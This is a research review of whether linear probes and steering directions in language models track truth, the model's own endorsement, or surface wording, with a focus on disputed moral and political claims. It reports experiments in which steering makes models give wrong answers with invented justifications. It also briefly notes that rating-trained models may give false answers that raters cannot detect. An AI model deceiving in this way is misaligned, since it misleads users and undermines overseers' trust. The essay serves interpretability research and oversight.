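Steering against the correct answer made models give wrong answers more often, frequently with an invented justification. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B correctly said that "ice" does not come before "house" alphabetically, because *i* comes after *h*. Under the strongest steering towards agreement, it wrote that *i* comes before *h* and accepted the claim. Mistral 7B, asked whether more than 20% of Americans have passports, at first put the figure at 16% and answered no. After slight steering towards yes, it put the figure at 65%,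 citing the US State Department both times. The steered answer was correct, but the figure changed only because of the steering.

A language model graded the reasoning. In Qwen2.5-14B, each unit of steering against the truth multiplied the odds of a false but consistent justification, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11 in the alphabet task and about 20 in the factual task. Sometimes steering changed only the answer, not the reasoning. When steered slightly towards "no", Qwen2.5-14B wrote that 43% of American adults had passports, concluded that this was more than 20%, and answered "No".

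Steering also changed the model's responses to open-ended prompts. Lu and colleagues asked the model to critically evaluate 30 statements, 22 on social questions such as a four-day working week and 8 on conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. As the steering strength rose, both its reasoning and its conclusions moved from opposing the statements to supporting them. The reasoning was sound 66.7% of the time at the strongest push towards opposition and 36.7% of the time at the strongest push towards support. Part of this gap may come from the choice of statements, since it is harder to argue soundly that the Earth is flat than that it isn't.

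These experiments show that the axis affects both judgements and the reasons given for them, but a truth direction could have the same effects. A model made to represent a claim as true would presumably agree with it and give reasons for it. Marks and Tegmark made models label false statements TRUE by adding a truth direction.

In a more informative test, the model had to pick one of two words, with no claim to judge. Steering shifted its choice in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no detectable effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". There is no obvious reason why steering along a pure truth direction would favour "happy" over "sad". However, Lu and colleagues report one combined effect for all 80 non-neutral pairs, a quarter of which were like "true" and "false".

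### How far the result holds across eight models

The full study covers eight chat models: five sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In all eight, steering shifted value judgements and ratings of news headlines, and raised the rate of false but consistent justifications. The effect on value judgements follows partly from the study's design, because Lu and colleagues chose a range of steering strengths over which those judgements changed steadily. The steering results on alphabetical order come from only four models, all Qwen, because the other four scored below 80% on the task without steering.

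The supplement compares the value-judgement axis with the alphabet axis in each model. It also tests how well component scores for the alphabet statements predict the model's own answers and the correct answers.

| Model | Correlation of scores on the two axes | Correlation of the axes themselves | AUROC for the model's answers | AUROC for the correct answers | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
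| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |

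The first column of numbers, like the weighted cosine, compares scores, so it can be high for two very different directions. Suppose the prompts that the model will answer "right" cluster around (3, 3) and those it will answer "wrong" cluster around (−3, −3), and that within each cluster the two entries vary independently, each with a variance of 0.09. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each gives scores near 3 for one cluster and near −3 for the other, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 9 / 9.09 = 0.99. When data fall into two tight groups, any two directions that separate the groups well will look nearly identical by this measure.

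The correlation between the axes themselves is a stricter test. In Qwen2.5-14B, the value axis correlated at 0.640 with the alphabet axis and 0.556 with the valence axis, or angles of roughly 50 and 56 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions would have a correlation close to 0, so the axes overlap substantially. But the axes from the two versions of the value task, A/B and 0 to 9, correlated at only 0.761. Changing the response format therefore moved the axis by about 40 degrees, compared with 50 for changing the subject from values to the alphabet. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their axis is not identical to the ones from single tasks. The evidence supports a large shared component better than a single axis.

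The AUROC columns are more direct evidence of whether the axis reflects truth or endorsement. In Qwen2.5-3B, the scores predicted the model's own answers almost perfectly but the correct answers much less well. From results like this, Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly reflects the model's internal confidence. In the 72B model, however, the scores separated true from false statements almost perfectly, even though 22% of the model's answers were wrong. The scores therefore matched the truth more closely than the model's answers did.

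Mistral's results are also hard to read as pure endorsement. Its answers were at chance on a balanced set, which would happen if it gave nearly every statement the same answer, yet its scores still ranked true statements above false ones 89% of the time. A score can rank statements correctly by truth and also predict the model's mistaken answers if the cut-off between "right" and "wrong" is in the wrong place.

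### Agreement or a preference for "yes"

A more basic problem is that every task used to build an axis asked the model for a judgement, and agreeing with the claim always meant giving the affirmative answer ("support", "positive" or "right"). The axis could therefore encode answer polarity, meaning whether the coming answer is affirmative or negative. The classification of single words is especially open to this reading, because "loss" is a negative word in English and a model can label it correctly without evaluating losses negatively.

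Some of the controls make the simplest version of this explanation unlikely. The answer symbols changed between tasks, from A and B to M and N to digits, so the axis does not just raise the probability of one word. The affirmative option came first in the two-way judgement prompts, but the rating scales ran from negative to positive and the word-pair test varied the order of the options, so a preference for the first option cannot explain all the results. Steering also affected open-ended arguments, not only one-word answers.

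None of the prompts in the supplement reverses the question so that a model that accepts the claim should answer no. An example would be "Is it wrong that *a* comes before *b*?" On such a question, the score on the axis should stay high if the axis records endorsement of the claim and drop if it records answer polarity.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) shows why this control matters. It asked models whether an action was wise and, in reversed versions, whether it was unwise or a mistake. Three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral-24B answered consistently, saying yes to "wise" on 19% to 36% of questions and to the reversed wordings on 75% to 90%. But some models mostly said no to both, answering yes to "wise" on 15% to 20% of questions and to the reversed wordings usually on 9% to 26%. A researcher who used only the "wise" wording would have mistaken these models' tendency to say no for caution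 about the action.

### When a model rejects its own correct answers

A better way to separate truth from endorsement is to find cases where they differ. Yi-Long Lu, who co-wrote the valence-assent study, later did this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), which compares correct answers that a model rejects with wrong answers that it endorses. A probe should score the rejected correct answers higher if it tracks correctness, and lower if it tracks endorsement.

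The study tested four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both correct and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for both answers. In one example, a model answered that 14 × 14 is 197 and gave that answer a 0.86 probability of being correct.

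The probes read the activations at the end of the original answer, before the question about the model's belief appeared, so the word "yes" or "no" could not affect the scores. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier study.

Lu first built an ordinary difference-of-means probe using only the correctness labels from one subject, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and direction of transfer, the probe ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones more often than not, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. A probe that followed correctness would have scored below 0.5.

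To see where this came from, Lu separated the two influences. Let μ be the average activation vector of a group of answers, with C and W for correct and wrong and E and R for endorsed and rejected. Then

endorsement direction = [ (μ_CE − μ_CR) + (μ_WE − μ_WR) ] / 2

correctness direction = [ (μ_CE − μ_WE) + (μ_CR − μ_WR) ] / 2.

The first direction compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the second compares correct with wrong answers while holding endorsement fixed. Their sum is μ_CE − μ_WR, the difference between the means for correct answers that the model endorses and wrong answers that it rejects. A probe trained only on these two groups would mix the two directions and still look like a truth probe.

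On the conflicting answers from the other subject, the endorsement direction ranked endorsed answers above rejected ones with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction had an AUROC of only 0.167 to 0.441, so it usually ranked wrong answers above correct ones. Its one clear success was within a single subject, mathematics, where Llama 3.1 8B's correctness direction, learned from some problems, had an AUROC of 0.693 on others.

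The reversal is odd, since the formula for the correctness direction is supposed to cancel out endorsement. One possible reason is that the yes-or-no split is coarse. If a model endorses correct answers somewhat more strongly than wrong ones, correct and wrong answers within the endorsed group still differ in endorsement. When Lu analysed all the answers together and held self-judgement fixed, correct answers still scored higher, but self-judgement had a larger effect in every transfer.

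The pattern mostly held on two more sets of questions, MMLU and TruthfulQA. For these, Lu also replaced "yes" and "no" with X and Y, and swapped which letter meant "correct". The endorsement direction still transferred better than the correctness direction in all 16 comparisons, though four were statistically inconclusive because very few correct answers had been rejected.

The models often misjudged their own answers. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75% of the wrong mathematics answers in the sample, and Qwen2.5-14B rejected 55% of the correct ones. The sample is also unusual by design, because it includes only confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The probes were trained on models' own answers, so the results may not carry over to probes trained on plain statements about cities, where truth and endorsement rarely differ. *The Anatomy of a Truth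 Direction* (2026) reports a possibly related pattern in small models, in which a single truth axis falls further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts that the model cannot produce increases.

The study is strong evidence that a probe can transfer between subjects without tracking correctness, but weaker evidence against the idea that the probe tracks what the model takes to be true. Suppose a model imperfectly estimates the probability that each answer is correct and endorses every answer with an estimate above 0.5. It would endorse a wrong answer with an estimate of 0.7 and reject a correct one with an estimate of 0.4. A probe that copied the estimates exactly would rank every endorsed wrong answer above every rejected correct one, which is the pattern that counts as following endorsement. Lu accepts that the measure cannot distinguish endorsement from a model's monitoring of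 its own correctness.

### Why agreed moral verdicts fit both accounts

The same ambiguity affects the transfer from facts to ethics. When a user describes a theft and the reply is "This is wrong", the reply is true if moral claims can be true, and the model would almost certainly endorse it. A probe that tracks truth and one that tracks endorsement should both give this reply a high score and "This is not wrong" a low one. Successful transfer to such items is therefore not evidence for one account over the other.

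High probe accuracy doesn't show whether a probe tracks truth or the model's endorsement. If a model agrees with the dataset's moral labels on 95% of the items, equally often for true and false verdicts, then a probe that perfectly records whether the model endorses each verdict has an AUROC of 0.95. A perfect truth probe would score 1. Ordinary probe errors could hide this small difference, which shrinks further as models agree with the labels more often.

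The format of these items makes it unlikely that the probe records only whether the described act is good or bad. The transfer that Ying and colleagues found therefore fits the "assent" half of the valence-assent axis better than the "valence" half. But nobody has shown that Ying and colleagues' factual probes found that axis. Lu and colleagues suggest that known truth directions may be projections of the valence-assent axis, but the truth axis they tested came from their own right-or-wrong prompts.

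Researchers could test the influence of goodness directly by varying it independently of truth. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used this kind of design for morality and grammar in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05), but moral goodness affected Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model scored the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77.

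In a second set of sentences, morality also affected the model's estimates of what an object in the background was worth. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of the activations, the correlation between these estimates and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 in the best case. The different kinds of "good" interfere with each other, but they don't all lie on one scale. Scores for morality and price were positively correlated in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B (0.37) and negatively correlated in a middle one (−0.80).

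A set of statements for truth probes could likewise include pleasant and unpleasant examples of both true and false statements, and add cases where truth, endorsement and the answer word differ. The table gives the score each account predicts when the model is asked whether it agrees, except where the question is reversed.

| Case | Truth | Endorsement | Goodness of the content | Affirmative answer |
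|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is wrong", said of a theft | high | high | low | high |
| "Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people" | high | high | low | high |
| "Is it wrong that 2 + 2 = 4?", answered "no" | high | high | no prediction | low |
| A false claim that the model endorses | low | high | no prediction | high |
| "Tea tastes better than coffee", if the model agrees | no prediction | high | no prediction | high |

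Only the last two cases separate truth from endorsement. The false claims would need to be ones the model gets wrong, as in Lu's study, and the probe should be trained on plain facts. For moral claims, the closest available test would use verdicts on which a model disagrees with the ETHICS labels. Those labels record a consensus, so the test would show whether the probe follows common opinion or the model's own view, but not whether it tracks moral truth.

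Questions of taste can help test this view because they have no factually correct answers. If a probe trained on statements about cities ranked the tastes a model professes above those it rejects, factual truth could not explain the ranking. The result would favour endorsement, though the model might also represent its tastes as if they were facts. If the probe did no better than chance, the shared direction could not be endorsement in general, and there would be less reason to expect the probe to reveal a model's stance on abortion.

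## The view that truth is encoded separately for each kind of statement

The truth and endorsement views both hold only if a direction learned from plain facts also works on other kinds of claim. Several studies have found that such directions often fail after fairly small changes to the statements, such as adding "not" or making them take two steps to check instead of one. If models encode truth separately for each kind of statement, a probe trained on statements about cities has learned only what the correct ones have in common, and its score for a claim about abortion may be meaningless.

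### From single facts to counting and arithmetic

The most systematic test is *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, in which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained logistic probes at every layer of four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Six of their nine tasks use the locations of cities, and the other three use arithmetic. The table shows where in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B truth became readable to probes trained and tested on the same task.

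| Task | Example (some shortened) | Layers where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | early to middle |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | early to middle |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | early to middle |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | early to middle |
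| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany. | late |
| Counting for two countries, six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 is in Greece. | late |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | late |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | late |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | late |

At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts also worked on negated facts, joined facts and two-city lists, but it did much worse on longer lists. Training on two-city lists, a harder task, didn't solve the problem. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained some information about the right count, but the two-city probe missed most of it. Performance dropped as soon as a list had three cities, probably because a model can handle two without counting, by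 checking each city separately. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation did worse on two operations and worse still on three.

All the city tasks use the same geographical knowledge, so missing facts can't explain the failures, but a lack of ability might. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers. Models of this size may count badly, and if so, their activations would contain little information about whether statements that require counting are true. Harder statements are also longer, and length alone could affect the activations.

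It is unclear which of these tasks a disputed claim resembles. To judge "The minimum wage does more harm than good", an economist would weigh many separate effects, which is more like counting than recalling where Paris is. But a model has also been trained on thousands of unqualified assertions about the minimum wage, and could retrieve a verdict without weighing those effects.

### Why a probe can get negations backwards

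A probe's accuracy depends on the layer even for simple facts. From layer 4, the single-fact probe was nearly perfect on statements like its training data. But in layers 4 to 10 it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negations well.

The two directions that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described explain how this can happen. Along the polarity-free direction, t_G, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity direction, t_P, the sides swap when a statement is negated. Measured from the midpoint of each group, the averages are then

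true affirmative: t_G + t_P

false affirmative: −t_G − t_P

true negated: t_G − t_P

false negated: −t_G + t_P.

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P (up to a factor of 2). The average true negated statement then gets the score

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²,

and the average false one gets the same score with the opposite sign. If the polarity direction is the longer of the two, the probe gets negations backwards. If the two are equally long, it can't tell true negations from false ones.

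The measurements roughly fit this account, although they used logistic probes. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the polarity-free direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the polarity-free direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing and not a general property of truth directions.

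One interpretation is that early layers mostly register that "Paris" and "France" belong together, and that the model has not yet applied the "not". A probe at such a layer would tend to give similar scores to "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France". If the same happened with "Abortion is morally wrong" and "Abortion is not morally wrong", a researcher who tested only one of the two sentences would mistake an association between words for the model's judgment of whether the claim is true.

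### Instructions and irrelevant context

Most truth probes read a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them. For single, negated and joined facts, the truth directions found with this wording were almost at right angles to those found without it in some layers. Differently worded instructions led to similar directions.

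The controls suggest that the shift depends more on reading the activations at a point where the model is about to reply than on the question itself. Replacing the question with "Green table running bright" still moved the directions, though less, and keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" left them close to the originals. Lu and colleagues also measured their valence-assent axis where the model is about to reply, whereas Ying and colleagues read activations from statements that the model was not asked to judge. The two studies could therefore have found different directions even if they had used the same model.

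Asking about correctness improved some transfer, but the nonsense words did not. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to the simple factual tasks without an instruction, but their average AUROC was 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearer for probes trained on counting. So a prompt can make the representations of different kinds of truth more similar, as well as shift a truth direction away from the one a researcher first found.

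Text that has nothing to do with a claim can also change its score. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues took grade-school science questions, such as which month has New York's shortest day, and scored an answer with and without a premise before it. A relevant premise, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, should change the score, but an irrelevant one should not. They measured the error as

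|score after irrelevant text − score alone| / |score after relevant premise − score alone|,

which is 0 for an ideal probe. For a logistic probe on Llama 2 7B, trained on answers without premises, the average error was 0.90 for irrelevant premises and 1.04 for strings of random characters. Random characters thus moved the score about as much as relevant evidence did. Training the probe on answers with premises lowered the errors to 0.58 and 0.52.

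On average, relevant premises raised the probes' scores for answers they supported and lowered the scores for answers they contradicted. But a researcher needs to know how much irrelevant text, such as a paragraph about football, moves the score before concluding that an argument or a persona prompt has changed a model's view of abortion.

### When statements stop looking familiar

A probe may fail on reworded statements because it learned the wrong direction, or because the model no longer separates true from false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the second possibility by training new probes on the altered statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that retraining a probe shows how much information about truth remains, but measuring transfer requires leaving the original probe unchanged.

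Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to that of Yoda in *Star Wars*, and machine-translated statements into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

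On simple true-or-false statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The same trend appeared across ten models and four datasets, but its size varied a lot. In one comparison, it was steepest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and nearly flat for Gemma 3 4B. The decline persisted on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording. Translation hurt the probes' performance more than its small effect on perplexity would predict, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the decline. Negation didn't harm retrained nonlinear probes, which suggests that the earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes' training data.

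Typos and Yoda's word order are unusual, and they may make a sentence harder to understand rather than its truth harder to represent. More natural changes can do less damage. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the linguistic register of medical questions left the truth direction largely intact. Switching to a different collection of questions damaged it much more, even when both collections came from exams.

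For disputed claims, these results are a reason for caution when comparing a probe's scores on slogans and careful paraphrases. The paraphrase may use less familiar wording than the slogan. If the probe separates true from false less well on unfamiliar wording, a weaker score for the paraphrase doesn't show that the model represents the claim as less likely to be true.

### How much the words alone give away

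Even a high score on a new dataset can mislead if the wording reveals the label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a classifier that sees only the text, in the form of short sequences of letters and words, and never the model's activations. This classifier's performance is the floor that the probe must beat. The share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves is

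U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg sets the ceiling for truth probes at 1, or perfect accuracy. The measure is approximate because a better text classifier could raise the floor.

Marks and Tegmark's work holds up fairly well. On their city statements, the text classifier was no better than guessing. On their number comparisons it scored 97% to 99%, because the number words alone usually predict the answer (a statement beginning "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true). A probe trained and tested on such comparisons therefore provides very little evidence of a truth representation. But when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the text classifier scored 49%, against 97% for the published probes. That gives U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. Transfer from cities and their negations to negated translations was similarly convincing, with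 a floor of 50% and probe accuracies of 96% and 99%.

The results were much worse for published probes that other researchers had trained to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but the text classifier reached 92% to 98%. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with those attributes, so the text contained many clues.

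Political claims are likely to resemble the conversations more than the city statements. If someone said "The death tax robs families of what they built", most Americans could guess the speaker's party from the phrase "death tax" without following the argument. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scored the slant of Reddit comments by matching their words and phrases to congressional speeches. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that "tax", "abortion" and "climate" were strong cues to a writer's politics, and so were "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

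Suppose a probe sorts political claims by party with 90% accuracy, and a text classifier trained on similar claims reaches 85%. Then U = (0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.33. On city statements with a floor of 50%, the same 90% would give U = 0.80. The political probe adds little to what the classifier can predict from vocabulary, even though both probes have the same raw accuracy.

Training only on statements about cities doesn't expose a truth probe or a text classifier to political vocabulary, so the classifier would probably score near chance on political claims. The probe could beat that baseline and still be responding to wording, because activations contain information about tone and word choice. If angry or partisan language happens to lie partly along the truth direction, the probe will rank one party's claims higher regardless of their content. The baseline for this test should therefore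 come from a text classifier trained on political claims.

Matched pairs would be a better test. "Voter ID laws reduce turnout" and "Voter ID laws do not reduce turnout" share nearly all their words, so vocabulary explains much less of any difference between their scores. But a probe trained on affirmative statements can misread "not", scoring true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Pairs such as "raise the estate tax" and "lower the estate tax" avoid negation, though a text classifier could still learn which party prefers "lower".

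### Whether poor transfer rules out a general direction

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, take the strongest position against a general truth direction. They had three models answer questions from seven collections and trained probes to tell the models' correct answers from their wrong ones. Probes transferred among general-knowledge collections but mostly failed between those and biology or mathematics. Training on six collections didn't solve the problem for the seventh, and neither did finding the best weighted sum of the six separate directions.

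Their geometric evidence is weaker than the title suggests. They call directions near-orthogonal when the cosine similarity is below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and unrelated directions in their main model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have cosines of about 0.02. Even a very low cosine doesn't guarantee that a direction will fail on other kinds of questions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and popular misconceptions had cosines below 0.15 with one another. Yet using the science direction to choose answers to related exam questions was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the models' own probabilities.

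The failures of transfer in the seven collections are harder to dismiss, but they concern detecting errors in a model's own answers. A model usually gives the answer it rates most likely, so a probe has to find signs of mistakes that the model didn't avoid. Telling whether a statement written by someone else is true may be easier, and it is closer to what a researcher does with disputed claims.

On ready-made answers, *The Confidence Manifold* also found poor transfer but reached a different conclusion. Probes trained on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, yet a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. The paper describes the failure as "one of orientation, not of absence". The information was clearly present, but separate directions for separate datasets would produce the same pattern.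 Training on several datasets and testing on one left out gives better evidence of a shared representation. This raised the average AUROC from 0.39 to 0.81 in Mistral 7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 in Qwen2 7B, though it barely helped the small GPT-2 models.

The datasets may also share a structure more complex than a single line. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained nonlinear probes on trivia questions using fewer and fewer of the main dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations. A few dozen dimensions preserved most of the performance on the same kind of question. Transfer to questions about obscure subjects held up with 256 dimensions, dropped sharply below that and was gone at 16. The dimensions that matter most for one dataset are therefore not enough for another, and a linear probe's failure is weak evidence about what a more flexible probe could find.

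Poor transfer is thus weak evidence against a general representation of truth, but it is a serious problem for anyone who uses a particular probe on a disputed claim. Researchers knew which negated statements were true, so they could see that probes got negations backwards. If a probe got claims about abortion backwards, its scores would look just as confident as correct ones and would not reveal the error.

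Some tests of a probe don't need labels. A claim and its negation should get opposite scores, and paraphrases should get similar ones. If irrelevant text or a change of layer reverses a probe's ranking of two claims, the ranking isn't a reliable sign of either truth or endorsement. But a probe could pass all of these tests by tracking which party would agree with a claim, since that also changes when the claim is negated and stays the same when it is paraphrased.

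## The view that belief cannot be tested where no answer is agreed

A sceptic could conclude that there is no way to test what a language model believes about questions such as abortion or free will. Checks that need no labels cannot show on their own that a probe reads a model's beliefs. Researchers normally also compare the probe's scores with correct answers, but these questions have no agreed answers to compare with. Herrmann and Levinstein provide the main argument for the sceptic's conclusion, although they do not go that far themselves.

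### Four standards for calling an internal state a belief

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that classifies sentences as true or false, or assigns them a level of confidence, and that affects what the model writes. They propose four standards for calling such a state a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Can researchers test it on "Abortion is morally wrong"? |
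|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | No, because there is no agreed answer |
| Coherence | The state obeys logic and probability and does not depend on wording | Yes |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for every subject | Only in part |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces text | Yes, but without a correct output to compare with |

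The argument for requiring accuracy is that true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text. This standard might suit value claims better, but they decided that reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

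Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on suitable questions, so a model could have a belief about abortion even though nobody can grade that belief as correct or incorrect. A researcher could establish a probe's accuracy on statements about cities, then extend the probe to abortion if the model represents truth uniformly across topics. They see this as the main benefit of a uniform representation. The sceptic's conclusion that such beliefs cannot be tested therefore follows only if nobody can establish uniformity either.

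The usual test for uniformity, transfer between subjects, relies on correct answers, although the definition doesn't mention them. Herrmann and Levinstein count it as a failure of uniformity if the direction for "true" on one subject is the direction for "false" on another. The transfer from facts to agreed moral verdicts makes such a reversal on abortion less likely, but still possible.

Coherence is easier to test because it doesn't require knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. The same applies to "Abortion is morally wrong" and its negation. "Abortion is morally wrong and Paris is in France" should also get about the same probability as "Abortion is morally wrong" alone, because the second half is almost certain. Mixed sentences like this could also provide some evidence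 about uniformity, since there is no obvious reason for the probabilities to combine correctly if the model encodes moral and factual claims in unrelated ways.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start recommending the newspaper. With a value claim, people may not agree on which advice is worse, but the advice should still change predictably. Suppose a model is advising someone who has promised to drive a brother home from hospital but has just been offered a concert ticket. If a researcher pushes "People should keep their promises" towards false, the model should become more likely to recommend the concert. Lu and colleagues came close to this test when they steered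 a model's arguments on social questions, although the axis they used may represent endorsement.

### Whether moral claims can be true at all

Moral claims may lack an agreed answer because they have no true answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* entry distinguishes the main positions by whether moral claims are meant to report facts and whether any of them are true. Moral realists accept both. On their view, "Abortion is morally wrong" has a correct label, so a truth probe could be right or wrong about it even if nobody could check. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to report facts but that none of them succeed. A perfect truth probe would then score "This is wrong" as false even when said of a theft, and many labels in the ETHICS dataset would be mistaken. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements are attempts to state truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia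 of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* entry gives the example of A. J. Ayer, who thought that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. If Ayer was right, there is no moral truth for a probe to detect, and its score could at most reflect something like approval or disapproval.

People say "It's true that stealing is wrong" as naturally as "It's true that Paris is in France", so a model trained on their writing could represent both sentences in the same way even if there are no moral truths. But the dispute over whether moral truths exist does affect what a researcher can conclude from a high score. A realist could treat the score as the model's opinion about a moral fact, while a non-cognitivist would have to treat it as an attitude.

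### Contrast-consistent search

If coherence can be tested without labels, perhaps researchers can also use it to find a truth direction without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They hoped to find what a model represents as true without relying on human labels or the model's own answers, so that the method could be used on questions people cannot grade. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and a model trained to earn high ratings may give false answers if the raters can't detect the errors.

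The researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻), and records the activations for both versions. The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". A linear probe *p* then turns each activation into a score between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over all questions of

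L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, is 0 when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every answer a score of 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only when at least one score is close to 0. The probe's verdict on the question is

[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] / 2,

and a value above 0.5 means "yes".

For the question "Is abortion morally wrong?", the probe might give "Yes" a score of 0.7 and "No" a score of 0.2. The consistency loss would then be (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss 0.2² = 0.04, and the verdict (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75. The table compares this with other possible scores.

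| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.55 |

A CCS probe has the same loss if all its answers are reversed. CCS can therefore divide questions into two groups, but the loss does not show which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions, which requires labels. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could, in principle, settle it without labels. A researcher could choose the assignment using plain facts, but this assumes that the same assignment holds for disputed claims.

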